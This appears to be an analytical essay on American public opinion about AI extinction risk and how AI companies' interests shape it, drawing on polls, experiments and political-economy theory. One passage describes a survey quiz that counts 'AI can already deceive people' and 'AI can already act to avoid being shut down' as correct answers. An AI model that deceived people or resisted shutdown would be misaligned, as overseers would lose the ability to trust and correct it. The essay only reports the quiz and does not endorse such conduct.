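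The figures are nearly identical, but the strength of opinion differs. Among non-users, 41% expected a very negative effect on jobs, compared with 26% of heavy users. For privacy, the figures were 51% and 39%. People who use AI may therefore be less strongly pessimistic about it, even where they are no more optimistic.

Use and opinion could be linked because experience reassures people, because people who already like AI use it more, or both. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and it had no questions about extinction. Even so, heavy users supported restraint almost as often as non-users did. Among heavy users, 63% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users, and 60% opposed new data centres in their area, compared with 64% of non-users.

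In YouGov's 2023 poll, frequent users of AI tools were more worried about extinction than people who never used them, which suggests that finding AI useful doesn't make it seem less dangerous. Age may explain part of this, because young adults were the most worried at the time and probably used AI more. The link may have changed since then.

### More use, less approval

US survey results since 2024 seem to conflict with the affect heuristic. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), as reported in AInauten's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Yet only 16% now expect AI to be good for society, while 40% expect it to be bad. Adults under 30 are more likely than the population as a whole both to use chatbots (66%) and to expect AI to be bad for society (48%).

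Public negativity about AI can rise as more people use it, even if using AI does reassure people. Suppose that 20% of users and 50% of non-users are negative about AI. If a third of the population uses it, 40% of the population is negative. If use rises to half the population and new users become as positive as existing ones, that figure falls to 35%. For negativity to rise, something else must worry people enough to outweigh this fall. News about jobs, fake videos and electricity bills could have had that effect.

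AI use has not grown steadily. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two 2026 surveys, the share of respondents who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. Expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed, while opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%.

### Who thinks a helpful product will destroy humanity?

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) found that 53% of adults thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, and that 85% of those who had tried chatbots called them helpful. These figures don't show that most chatbot users hold both views, because the first covers all adults and the second covers only the 58% who had tried a chatbot. Those who found one helpful made up about 49% of all adults (0.58 × 0.85).

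The two groups, 49% and 53% of adults, add up to 102%, so at least 2% of adults must belong to both. The overlap could be as high as 49%, and the published totals don't narrow that range. If finding a chatbot helpful were unrelated to expecting destruction, about 26% of adults would belong to both groups.

Younger adults' answers are better evidence that people can hold both attitudes. About 81% of under-30s in the poll had used a chatbot, and 88% of those users found it helpful, or about 71% of the age group. In a separate question, 42% of under-30s expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least 13% of under-30s must have held both views. A mostly negative effect is far milder than destruction, and figures for a single age group are less precise than those for the whole sample, but an overlap of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

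Users' liking for chatbots may also be too mild to affect their views on extinction risk. Most of the 85% who called chatbots helpful said they were only somewhat helpful, and a third of users rarely used one. Overall, 40% of users felt mostly positive about their experience, and 41% felt equally positive and negative.

### The chatbot and the future

People may feel differently about the chatbot on their phone than about AI in general. They do seem to separate AI's effect on themselves from its effect on everyone else. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 32% expected a mostly negative effect on their own life and 47% expected a mostly negative effect on humanity. Pew's 2026 figures have a similar gap, with 31% expecting AI to affect them badly and 40% expecting it to harm society.

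People also distinguish between whether AI is helpful and whether it is safe. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that two thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe, while half did not trust it to be helpful. So at least a sixth of Americans distrusted AI's safety but not its helpfulness.

Some people expect AI both to bring large benefits and to destroy humanity. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 60% thought AI was likely to help solve problems such as cancer and climate change, and 53% thought it was likely to destroy humanity, so at least 13% must have given both answers. The poll offered no "not sure" option for these predictions, and people who tend to agree with whatever a pollster suggests would inflate the overlap. The two expectations are compatible, though, because a system able to cure cancer might also be able to do great harm.

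AI differs from X-rays and food preservatives because its usefulness may also make it seem more dangerous. A preservative that keeps food fresh for longer is not obviously more dangerous. But when a chatbot does something impressive, a user may take it as evidence that AI is becoming powerful, and most arguments for extinction risk start from that power. A good experience with a chatbot could therefore lower fear by making AI more likeable and raise it by making AI seem more capable. If both effects are real, a simple comparison of users with non-users would show only the net effect, which could be close to zero.

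The affect heuristic can be consistent with all of this, since it concerns a person's feeling about a specific thing, and chatbots and superintelligence are different things. That makes the theory hard to test on AI unless researchers measure each feeling separately. They could give a good AI assistant to a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users for several weeks, then ask everyone how much they like the assistant, how capable they think AI will become and how likely they think extinction is. If liking the product influences beliefs about the future, the people given the assistant should rate extinction as less likely than the others do.

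The evidence so far suggests that AI's usefulness has a limited effect on how dangerous it seems. Usefulness probably makes the AI that people already use seem less threatening, and it is associated with a better opinion of AI's overall effect on the country. But many Americans still tell pollsters that a future AI could destroy humanity.

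## What would people give up to reduce the danger?

People who find AI both useful and dangerous have to decide how much of its usefulness to give up. Pollsters rarely ask about this directly. Many of their questions about restraint include no downside. In others, the downside is slower development or losing ground to China, and it is hardly ever financial.

### Restraint at little or no cost

Large majorities of US voters support AI safety rules when survey questions include no trade-off. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters, in which 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. The second rule could delay new medicines by years, but the question left out that possibility.

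Support barely falls when people are told that safety measures could slow AI development. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% backed independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe a Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to get AI right the first time even if that delayed breakthroughs.

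But a slowdown is a sacrifice only for people who like the current speed. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Most of that 64% would probably welcome slower development. Even if all of them backed Quinnipiac's standards, another 22 points of support must have come from people who did not think AI was moving too fast and so were accepting a slowdown they had not asked for.

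A similar gap appeared in a 2023 survey described in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024). In that survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but only 49% said the pace was too fast. The difference, about a fifth of respondents, may reflect people who would accept a slowdown as a precaution or people who tend to agree with survey statements.

Support for regulation is lower when the question also mentions a benefit of regulating less. In August 2026, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

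### Slowing down or stopping

Quinnipiac also offered four positions on what US companies should do. Of the respondents, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News likewise concluded in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Other pollsters found far more support for stopping. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, reported one of the highest figures. The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023 and now wants a ban on superintelligence. The table shows how much the results vary with the other answers respondents could choose.

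| Poll | Proposal | Alternative | Support for the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban systems more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Slow down, or two other positions | 30% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause development | Continue because of the benefits | 48% |
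| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | No regulation | 63% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Pause immediately until safety is proven | None (support or oppose) | just under two thirds |

A voter who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would count as against a ban in one of the AI Policy Institute's questions and for it in the other. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of voters must have switched sides like this. The institute interprets the 63% more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition, which seems right. Bryson Gillette's respondents could support several approaches at once. Nearly three quarters of them backed slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third must have backed both that and an immediate pause.

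Many people also oppose superintelligence in particular. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that in a later Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters, 58% opposed companies building it. However, people also see what they might miss without it. In the 2025 survey, 67% called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% called possible human extinction a good reason not to.

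### Falling behind China

Politicians who oppose strict rules often argue that China would overtake the United States. Voters seem unmoved by this argument when it is put mildly. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach to manage AI's risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In a 2024 poll reported by TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach over racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI.

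Neither question included the condition that a careful country would lose the race, so optimistic respondents could choose caution and still expect to win. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that in an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority still chose stricter rules when told that these might give China the lead. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, but the margin was smaller than among Democrats.

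Politico's September poll was much closer, with 43% willing to fall behind other countries for the sake of safety and 37% unwilling. Timing probably doesn't explain the weaker support, because fear of extinction had, if anything, risen by then. The majority for restraint seems to shrink when people are asked to accept losing the race rather than only risk losing it, though this is an inference from separate polls with different samples. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, also reported that the prospect of China taking the lead can weaken support for limits, which started at 66% in its survey.

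How much this sacrifice matters to people depends on how much they want their country to lead. In the Gallup survey, 79% called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% considered US leadership extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important and 22% not too or not at all important. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), slightly under half of respondents to the AP-NORC poll considered competing with China a highly important aim for the government, far fewer than said the same of human control.

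Older Americans have the most conflicting wishes, since many evidently want the United States to lead in a technology that worries them. Pew found that 56% of people aged 65 and over considered US leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters over 65 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35.

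An agreement that also bound China would remove much of this conflict. In focus-group-style message tests, *AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026) found that some conservative men worried that nothing would make China restrain itself if the United States did. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, so they may have objected mainly to the United States restraining itself alone.

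### What experiments can add

Comparing polls is a poor way to measure the effect of a cost, because the pollster, date and wording also differ between polls. A choice experiment avoids this by showing people pairs of policies whose features, including price, vary at random. If people choose the cheaper policy more often, the price must be the reason, since it varies independently of the other features.

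Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Participants chose between proposals for governing AI at work, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and operated nationally or internationally.

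Proposals that put safety first were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those that put innovation first. This gap understates the preference for safety, because some pairs contained two proposals with the same goal. Suppose half the pairs did, and safety proposals won 56% of their contests overall. Safety proposals win exactly half their contests against each other, so they would have to win about 62% against innovation proposals to average 56%.

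A 62% win rate is still far less lopsided than Gallup's 80% to 9%. Participants had other features to consider, and even the innovation proposals were forms of regulation. The preference for safety was strong in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in India, and not statistically significant in China. Chinese participants also preferred national to international regulation, and Americans had no clear preference. An international agreement may therefore be least popular in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most to it.

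Lundgren and Tallberg didn't vary prices, economic growth or access to products. An earlier experiment, in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, randomly assigned Americans to read different arguments about an AI arms race, but didn't vary what they would have to give up to act on those arguments. No published experiment appears to have asked people to choose between AI policies with different household costs, or between a safer policy and keeping their chatbot.

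Research on climate change suggests that such costs would affect support. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve (2013) randomly varied the features of global climate agreements in surveys in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. Support was higher when an agreement cost households less and when more countries took part. In a 2018 AP-NORC poll, 57% of Americans were willing to pay $1 a month to combat climate change, but 68% opposed paying $10. If AI is similar, the share who accept slower development (86%) is a poor guide to how many would accept a higher bill.

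Economists can calculate how much people should be willing to pay, given certain assumptions. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner acting for society's benefit would give up at least 70% of a year's consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Someone who would refuse $10 a month may think the risk is much smaller, doubt the money would reduce it, or not have done the calculation.

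### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

People may also doubt a danger because they dislike the remedy. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) called this solution aversion. They noticed that US conservatives doubted climate science much more than liberals did, and suspected this was partly because conservatives disliked the usual remedies, such as taxes and regulation.

To test this, they gave people the same forecast of global warming but varied the remedy that came with it. Among Republicans, 22% accepted that temperatures would rise at least as much as forecast when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was free-market technology. Democrats' belief did not depend on the remedy.

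Liberals can react the same way. In another of the experiments, people who favoured gun control saw violent home break-ins as less of a problem when they read an argument that strict gun laws left homeowners less able to defend themselves.

These experiments had only 120 to 188 participants each, so the gap between 22% and 55% comes from at most a few dozen Republicans per group. Larger studies of a related question have given mixed support. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2015) asked 3,000 people in the United States and England about the validity of a climate study. Participants disagreed less along cultural lines if they had first read about geoengineering (large technological interventions in the climate) than if they had first read about limits on emissions. Malcolm Fairbrother (2016) found that telling people in Britain about one form of geoengineering did not change most people's trust in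 climate science, but increased it among conservatives he had first asked about paying taxes. Neither study exactly repeats the original, but together they suggest that solution aversion exists and is probably weaker, and more dependent on the setting, than the first figures imply.

Nobody seems to have tested solution aversion on AI extinction risk. A researcher could give all participants the same warning, then tell a random third that the remedy is a government ban, another third that it is private investment in safety research, and the rest nothing about remedies. If solution aversion applies here, people who dislike regulation would find the warning least believable when it came with the ban.

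For now, the polls suggest that Republicans may dislike the remedy more than they doubt the danger. In Politico's survey, Harris voters were 10 points more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. According to Landymore, they were 14 points more likely to support a pause (58% against 44%). The difference between the two gaps is too small to tell us much. But conservatives' fear of extinction stayed level in September, while liberals' fear rose, when the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was promoting a ban on superintelligence. If dislike of the remedy strongly reduced belief in the danger, conservatives' fear might have fallen. Solution aversion could still have played a part, because conservatives might also have become more worried if someone else had proposed the ban.

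### Does a financial stake change belief?

People have a more personal reason to doubt a problem when the remedy threatens their income. Suppose coal miners worry less about climate change than other people. Some may have talked themselves out of worrying. Others may have been unworried before they took the job, or may believe in the danger and object only to closing the mine. A survey that only compares miners with everyone else cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

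There is good evidence that people oppose policies that threaten their industry. Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve (2019) found that people who worked in polluting industries were 7 percentage points less likely to support international climate cooperation than people in cleaner ones. In Norway, Tvinnereim and Ivarsflaten (2016) found that fossil fuel workers were more likely than others to oppose climate measures that would be costly for their industry, but about as likely to support other measures. If these workers had simply stopped believing in climate change, they should have been less supportive of all the measures.

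Self-selection can look like a change of belief. Laura Bakkensen and Lint Barrage surveyed Rhode Island residents and found that those in high-risk coastal areas tended to worry less about flooding than their exposure warranted. People with little fear of floods are more willing to buy homes there, so the owners can be unusually relaxed about flooding even if buying a home didn't change their beliefs.

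Nuclear power stations present the same difficulty. In surveys for the nuclear industry, the polling firm Bisconti Research has repeatedly found that large majorities of people living near US plants favour nuclear energy, even after excluding households with a plant employee. Wages from the plant therefore can't fully explain the support. But neighbours may benefit from the taxes the plant pays and the customers it brings to local businesses, they may have become used to it, and frightened people may have moved away or never moved in.

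The clearest evidence that a stake can change belief comes from experiments that assign the stake at random, so participants cannot choose it. Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) had pairs of students play the two sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and paid them for accurately predicting what a real judge would award. Students playing the injured motorcyclist predicted higher awards than those playing the driver. When students learned their role before reading the evidence, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. Knowing their side seems to have affected how students read the evidence, even though a biased prediction could cost them money.

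In an experiment before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo (2019) gave randomly chosen voters small amounts of Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, or money to invest in them. This financial stake made the voters more likely to support parties that favoured the peace process, and more aware of the economic risks of conflict, which threatened the value of their assets.

That result complicates the common assumption that investors will ignore whatever is bad for business. Extinction would kill an AI company's shareholders along with everyone else, but regulation could reduce the value of their shares much sooner. How much an investor thinks about each threat may depend on how likely and how near it seems.

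### AI workers, shareholders and heavy users

In the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, 52% of people who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of tech workers in general. A commercial stake could explain the difference, but so could enthusiasm that led people into the job. Heavily regulated development was the AI workers' most popular approach, so at least a few of them must have contradicted themselves by supporting both. The 52% is also imprecise, because AI workers make up a small part of any general survey.

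People with little knowledge of AI supported unrestricted development as often as tech workers did (39%), presumably without the same stake in it. The survey measured knowledge with a quiz about what AI can already do, and people with high scores were the most opposed to continuing development under current conditions. But the quiz treated "AI can already deceive people" and "AI can already act to avoid being shut down" as correct answers. People who had read warnings about AI would have known those answers, so the score partly measures exposure to the warnings.

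Selection could also make AI workers either more or less worried about extinction than other people. Someone who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to work on it, or may join a company to make AI safer. To find out whether the job changes people's beliefs, researchers would need to question the same people before they were hired, while they worked there and after they left. No public study seems to have done this for AI extinction risk.

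There appears to be no good study of AI shareholders either. Researchers could copy Jha and Shayo's method by randomly giving some people shares in an AI company and others shares in a supermarket, then asking both groups about extinction and regulation. If the AI shareholders opposed regulation more but feared extinction just as much, owning the shares would have changed their view of regulation but not their belief about the danger.

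Lundgren and Tallberg found that highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs preferred safety to innovation less strongly than others did. They may gain more from AI, own more shares or trust new technology more. The experiment can't show which of these matters, because it didn't vary participants' income or occupation.

Heavy users of AI benefit from the product but don't necessarily share in its profits. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 39% of daily users supported unrestricted development. But Rutgers found that worry about AI was common among daily users, and heavy users in the Annenberg survey supported regulation almost as much as non-users did. None of these surveys asked users whether they would accept a worse chatbot or give up chatbots altogether.

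Researchers could estimate that loss in dollars by adapting a study of Facebook. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) asked users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, then paid some of them to do it. The median user wanted about $100. Researchers could make the same offer to chatbot users and test whether those who demanded the most money were also the least worried about extinction.

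## How do companies that profit from a danger affect its recognition?

A shareholder who dislikes AI regulation can do little beyond voting against it, but a company can hire lobbyists, pay for research and finance election campaigns. In 2025 Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Yet large majorities of Americans tell pollsters that they want AI rules, and voters greatly outnumber companies. Political scientists have several explanations for how a few companies can still prevail, and one of them also predicts when the companies should lose.

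### Why small groups often win

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups are often worse than small ones at acting on their shared interests. If a law would benefit everyone in a group, each member gains from its passage whether or not they campaigned for it, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. The temptation is weaker in a small group whose members have a lot at stake, because one member's effort can make a difference and that member keeps a large share of the gain.

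Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI companies $10 billion and be worth $300 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $90 billion and the companies would lose $50 billion. Suppose also that a $50 million campaign for or against the rule could change its chance of passing by one percentage point. A campaign for the rule would be worth 1% of $300, or $3, to each citizen. A campaign against it would be worth 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million, to each company, so one company would pay for the whole campaign alone.

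Preventing extinction benefits the largest possible group, including future generations. But Olson also saw that a large group can get what it wants if one member cares enough to pay the whole cost. Rich people who fear AI could do this, and some of them got rich from AI. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have given money to oppose the industry's main campaign network.

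The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this reasoning in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). He sorted regulation into four types, according to whether people expect its costs and benefits to fall on a few or on many.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs fall on many |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits go to a few | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as unions and employers do over labour law | Client politics: a small group quietly gains at everyone's expense, as when a trade restricts who may enter it |
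| Benefits go to many | Entrepreneurial politics: an organised industry resists a rule that would help the public, such as car safety standards | Majoritarian politics: everyone pays and everyone gains, as with state pensions |

Limits on frontier AI, the most capable systems, fit best under entrepreneurial politics. A rule that stopped developers from building more powerful systems until they could prove them safe would cost a handful of companies and their investors a great deal, while everyone else would gain a reduction in risk they could not see.

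Wilson's types depend on the costs people perceive. A slowdown would delay medicines and leave the public with worse products, but most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so few of them would notice this as a loss. They would notice losing their chatbots, so a rule that took those away could make the politics majoritarian. Some AI companies might gain from particular rules that hurt their rivals, such as a licence that only rich companies could afford, and this would make it interest-group or client politics. They are less likely to gain from a halt, which would stop the leading companies from selling their next product.

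Data centres fall into a different category of Wilson's scheme from frontier development. A household beside a proposed site expects noise and higher bills, so the benefits of blocking it go to a few people with a strong reason to organise. This may be one reason why opponents of AI did so well in local votes but have done much less well against frontier development.

Wilson thought that entrepreneurial politics usually needs someone who can turn a vague public feeling into pressure on lawmakers. His best-known example is Ralph Nader, who campaigned for safer cars. In 1966, the Senate found out that General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and the company's president had to apologise in public. Congress passed a car safety law later that year. Coxon and Senator Sanders have tried to do something similar for AI, but their efforts have not yet led to a law.

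### Power that needs no lobbyist

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom described how businesses can influence government without campaigning. Governments need jobs, growth and tax revenue, which depend on companies deciding to invest. Although a government can forbid companies to do certain things, it cannot easily order them to build factories. Officials therefore avoid policies that might frighten investors, often before any company has complained.

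O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema, sees this happening in AI, where governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their "domestic champions". President Trump's worry about losing the AI race fits this description. Lindblom's idea is hard to test, though, because the record looks the same whether a minister drops a bill to please investors or because it was a bad bill. Companies' power also has limits. Voters in dozens of American towns turned down large investments in data centres, partly because they saw few jobs in them.

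In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed. Few voters cared about takeovers, so politicians had little to gain by learning about them and left the details to people who seemed to understand the subject, many of whom worked for the companies. Managers' expertise counted for less on executive pay, because voters noticed the issue and politicians could win or lose votes over it.

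If Culpepper is right, AI companies should have less influence as the public pays more attention to AI. This applies to each issue separately, so a public that is furious about data centres may still leave companies free to decide how new models are tested. We should also expect companies to prefer settling issues where few people are watching.

### The tobacco strategy

A company can also try to keep the public from believing in the danger. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) recounts how the heads of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, after scientists had begun to link smoking to cancer. The executives decided to call for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly.

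The next month the companies published a statement in more than 400 newspapers promising to pay for research into smoking and health. They set up a committee to fund scientists, some of whom did respectable work on other possible causes of cancer. The companies could then tell journalists that it was still an open question whether smoking caused cancer. A 1969 memo at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson included the line "Doubt is our product." In 2006 a US federal judge found that the companies had deceived the public for decades.

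The strategy works because a company only needs the scientific argument to seem unfinished, which gives politicians who would prefer not to act an excuse to wait. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that other industries, including fossil fuels, later used the same methods, sometimes with the same scientists.

In 2018 Seth Baum considered whether AI companies might use doubt about superintelligence as a political tool. *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, a summary of his argument from his Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, concludes that people sometimes used such doubt politically, but far less than doubt about climate change. Baum expected that to change only if advanced AI was profitable and regulation threatened the profits, and neither was clear at the time.

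Baum thought that if companies did adopt the strategy, it could work even better than it had for tobacco. They would not have to invent sceptics, because many AI researchers already doubted that superintelligence was near or possible. Nobody can safely settle the question by experiment, because building a superintelligence might cause the catastrophe. Many of the leading experts work for the companies, as if tobacco growers had employed most of the specialists in lung cancer. Some of the companies also run the search engines and social networks through which people would hear about the danger.

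Baum did not call every sceptic insincere. He distinguished doubt meant to help understand a question from doubt meant to achieve something else, and admitted that one statement can do both. Some computer scientists disliked talk of superintelligence because exaggerated promises had twice led to a collapse in research funding. That gave them a motive for doubt, but it was also a reasonable lesson from experience. The sceptics might also be right, and some regulation might do more harm than good. Several prominent sceptics are also hostile to the industry. Timnit Gebru, for instance, thinks that talk of extinction serves the people who invest in AI.

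### Is fear good for business?

Gebru's complaint is the reverse of Baum's, though Baum had briefly acknowledged that companies might voice concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their care for the environment.

Kayser-Bril, who writes for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that this happened. Early in 2023, European politicians were negotiating a law about present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. That spring, executives used open letters to call for a pause, which none of them observed, and to warn of extinction. By September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating their words and praising the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked than that they held a secret meeting like the one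 at the Plaza.

O'Sullivan adds a financial motive to the charge. An executive who says that AI could end humanity is also saying that it will be extraordinarily powerful, which helps justify a company's high valuation. The warning also makes the executive seem indispensable, as one of the few people who understand the danger well enough to manage it. In *Why Are We Paying So Much Attention to Sam Altman?*, Aronoff (2026) complains that Altman gets to dominate the conversation about AI, which benefits OpenAI whether or not he means what he says.

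Most of this evidence shows that the warnings could have helped the companies and came at a convenient moment, but it does not show why anyone gave them. To show that attention has moved to distant dangers, O'Sullivan points out that President Biden's 2023 order on AI put its most forceful duties on developers of the largest models. Those developers included the companies whose leaders had issued the warnings, so if they had hoped that fear would bring light regulation, their plan was risky. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not make people less concerned about present harms, so if the warnings distracted anyone, it was probably officials and journalists.

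Some people who make this charge also have a commercial stake. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that dismissed extinction risk and compared the AI executives calling for regulation to bootleggers, who profited from the ban on alcohol. He later became one of the largest donors to the campaign against AI regulation.

### What the companies said and what they lobbied for

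The accounts make different predictions, and sincere concern makes a third set.

| If a company is | it should say | and lobby for |
|---|---|---|
| manufacturing doubt | extinction is speculation and needs more study | no new rules until there is proof |
| promoting fear for profit | AI may soon be dangerously powerful, but the company can handle it | voluntary promises, or rules that hurt rivals more |
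| sincerely worried | the same thing to every audience, even at a cost | binding rules that limit the company itself |

Lobbying is better evidence than speeches, because a speech costs almost nothing. But official disclosures mostly list amounts and topics, not the positions companies took. Issue One, a group that wants to reduce the influence of money in politics, reports that Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying between April and June 2026, Alphabet $5.3 million, Anthropic $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Anthropic, the company best known for warnings, spent about a third as much as Meta, whose leaders did not sign the 2023 statement. These totals don't show how much of the money concerned AI safety, and Meta and Alphabet have many other issues to lobby on.

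Company positions on particular laws are more revealing. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes that weakened it, then said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk, who owned an AI company, supported it, but the governor vetoed it. The next year the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, introduced a milder transparency bill, which Anthropic endorsed and which became law. OpenAI asked the governor to let companies comply by meeting federal or European standards instead. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) describes the transparency legislation as the centre of a fight that divided the industry.

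Meta comes closest to the tobacco pattern. Its chief AI scientist until late 2025, Yann LeCun, publicly ridiculed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, and the company has set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. But LeCun argued his position in detail and appeared to believe it, so he is the kind of sceptic Baum warned against calling insincere. The tobacco case was so damning because companies privately accepted the danger while paying others to deny it, and no public document shows an AI company doing the same with extinction risk.

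OpenAI's record fits the promotion account better. In May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency for powerful AI. The following month TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to soften the European law. In 2025 the company asked the White House to shield AI developers from state laws, and Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. Nick Penniman, the founder of Issue One, says some industry leaders are in effect asking for rules that don't do too much (Mills). One innocent explanation is that Altman came to fear a Chinese lead more than an American accident. Even so, after Altman had warned of extinction, OpenAI grew less willing to accept binding limits as its products became more valuable.

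Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a non-profit that opposes blocking state laws unless adequate federal safeguards replace them (WYSU (2026)). It gave a second $20 million in late July, according to Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*. Some members of Congress told Earle that they suspected a disguised attempt to shut out competitors. The former diplomat James Andrew Lewis pointed out that a company can gain from regulation that hinders its rivals.

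The suspicion is reasonable but doesn't fit the state laws very well. California's law and the similar one in New York put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic and its largest rivals but not most start-ups. Anthropic may still find the rules cheaper to follow than its rivals do, because it already published much of what the rules require. A harder test would be whether Anthropic supports a limit that hurts it at least as much as anyone else. Amodei's September essay in favour of pacing AI progress was a step towards that, but supporting a slowdown that everyone else would have to join is easier than slowing down alone.

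### Warnings before there was anything to sell

Defenders of the executives reply that several of them feared AI long before it made them any money. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that AI worried him more than any other risk to humanity this century. Musk tweeted in 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a remark O'Sullivan quotes. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched and more than seven years before ChatGPT, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

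These statements make it very unlikely that the executives invented the danger to sell chatbots, but fear of AI may still have been useful to them from the start. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. That argument helped attract money and talent to OpenAI. A person can believe a warning and also benefit from it, and after ten years of both, even that person may find it hard to tell which matters more.

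AI companies disagree about extinction risk, which also makes it hard to explain their statements by the interests of a single "industry". If either warning of extinction or doubting it were simply good for business, all the companies should take the same position. Their commercial positions differ, and so do the people who run them. By 2026 they were carrying on the disagreement through an election campaign.

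### Leading the Future and its opponents

In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network and its affiliates had raised $125 million by the end of that year, according to NOTUS. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor. The network supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

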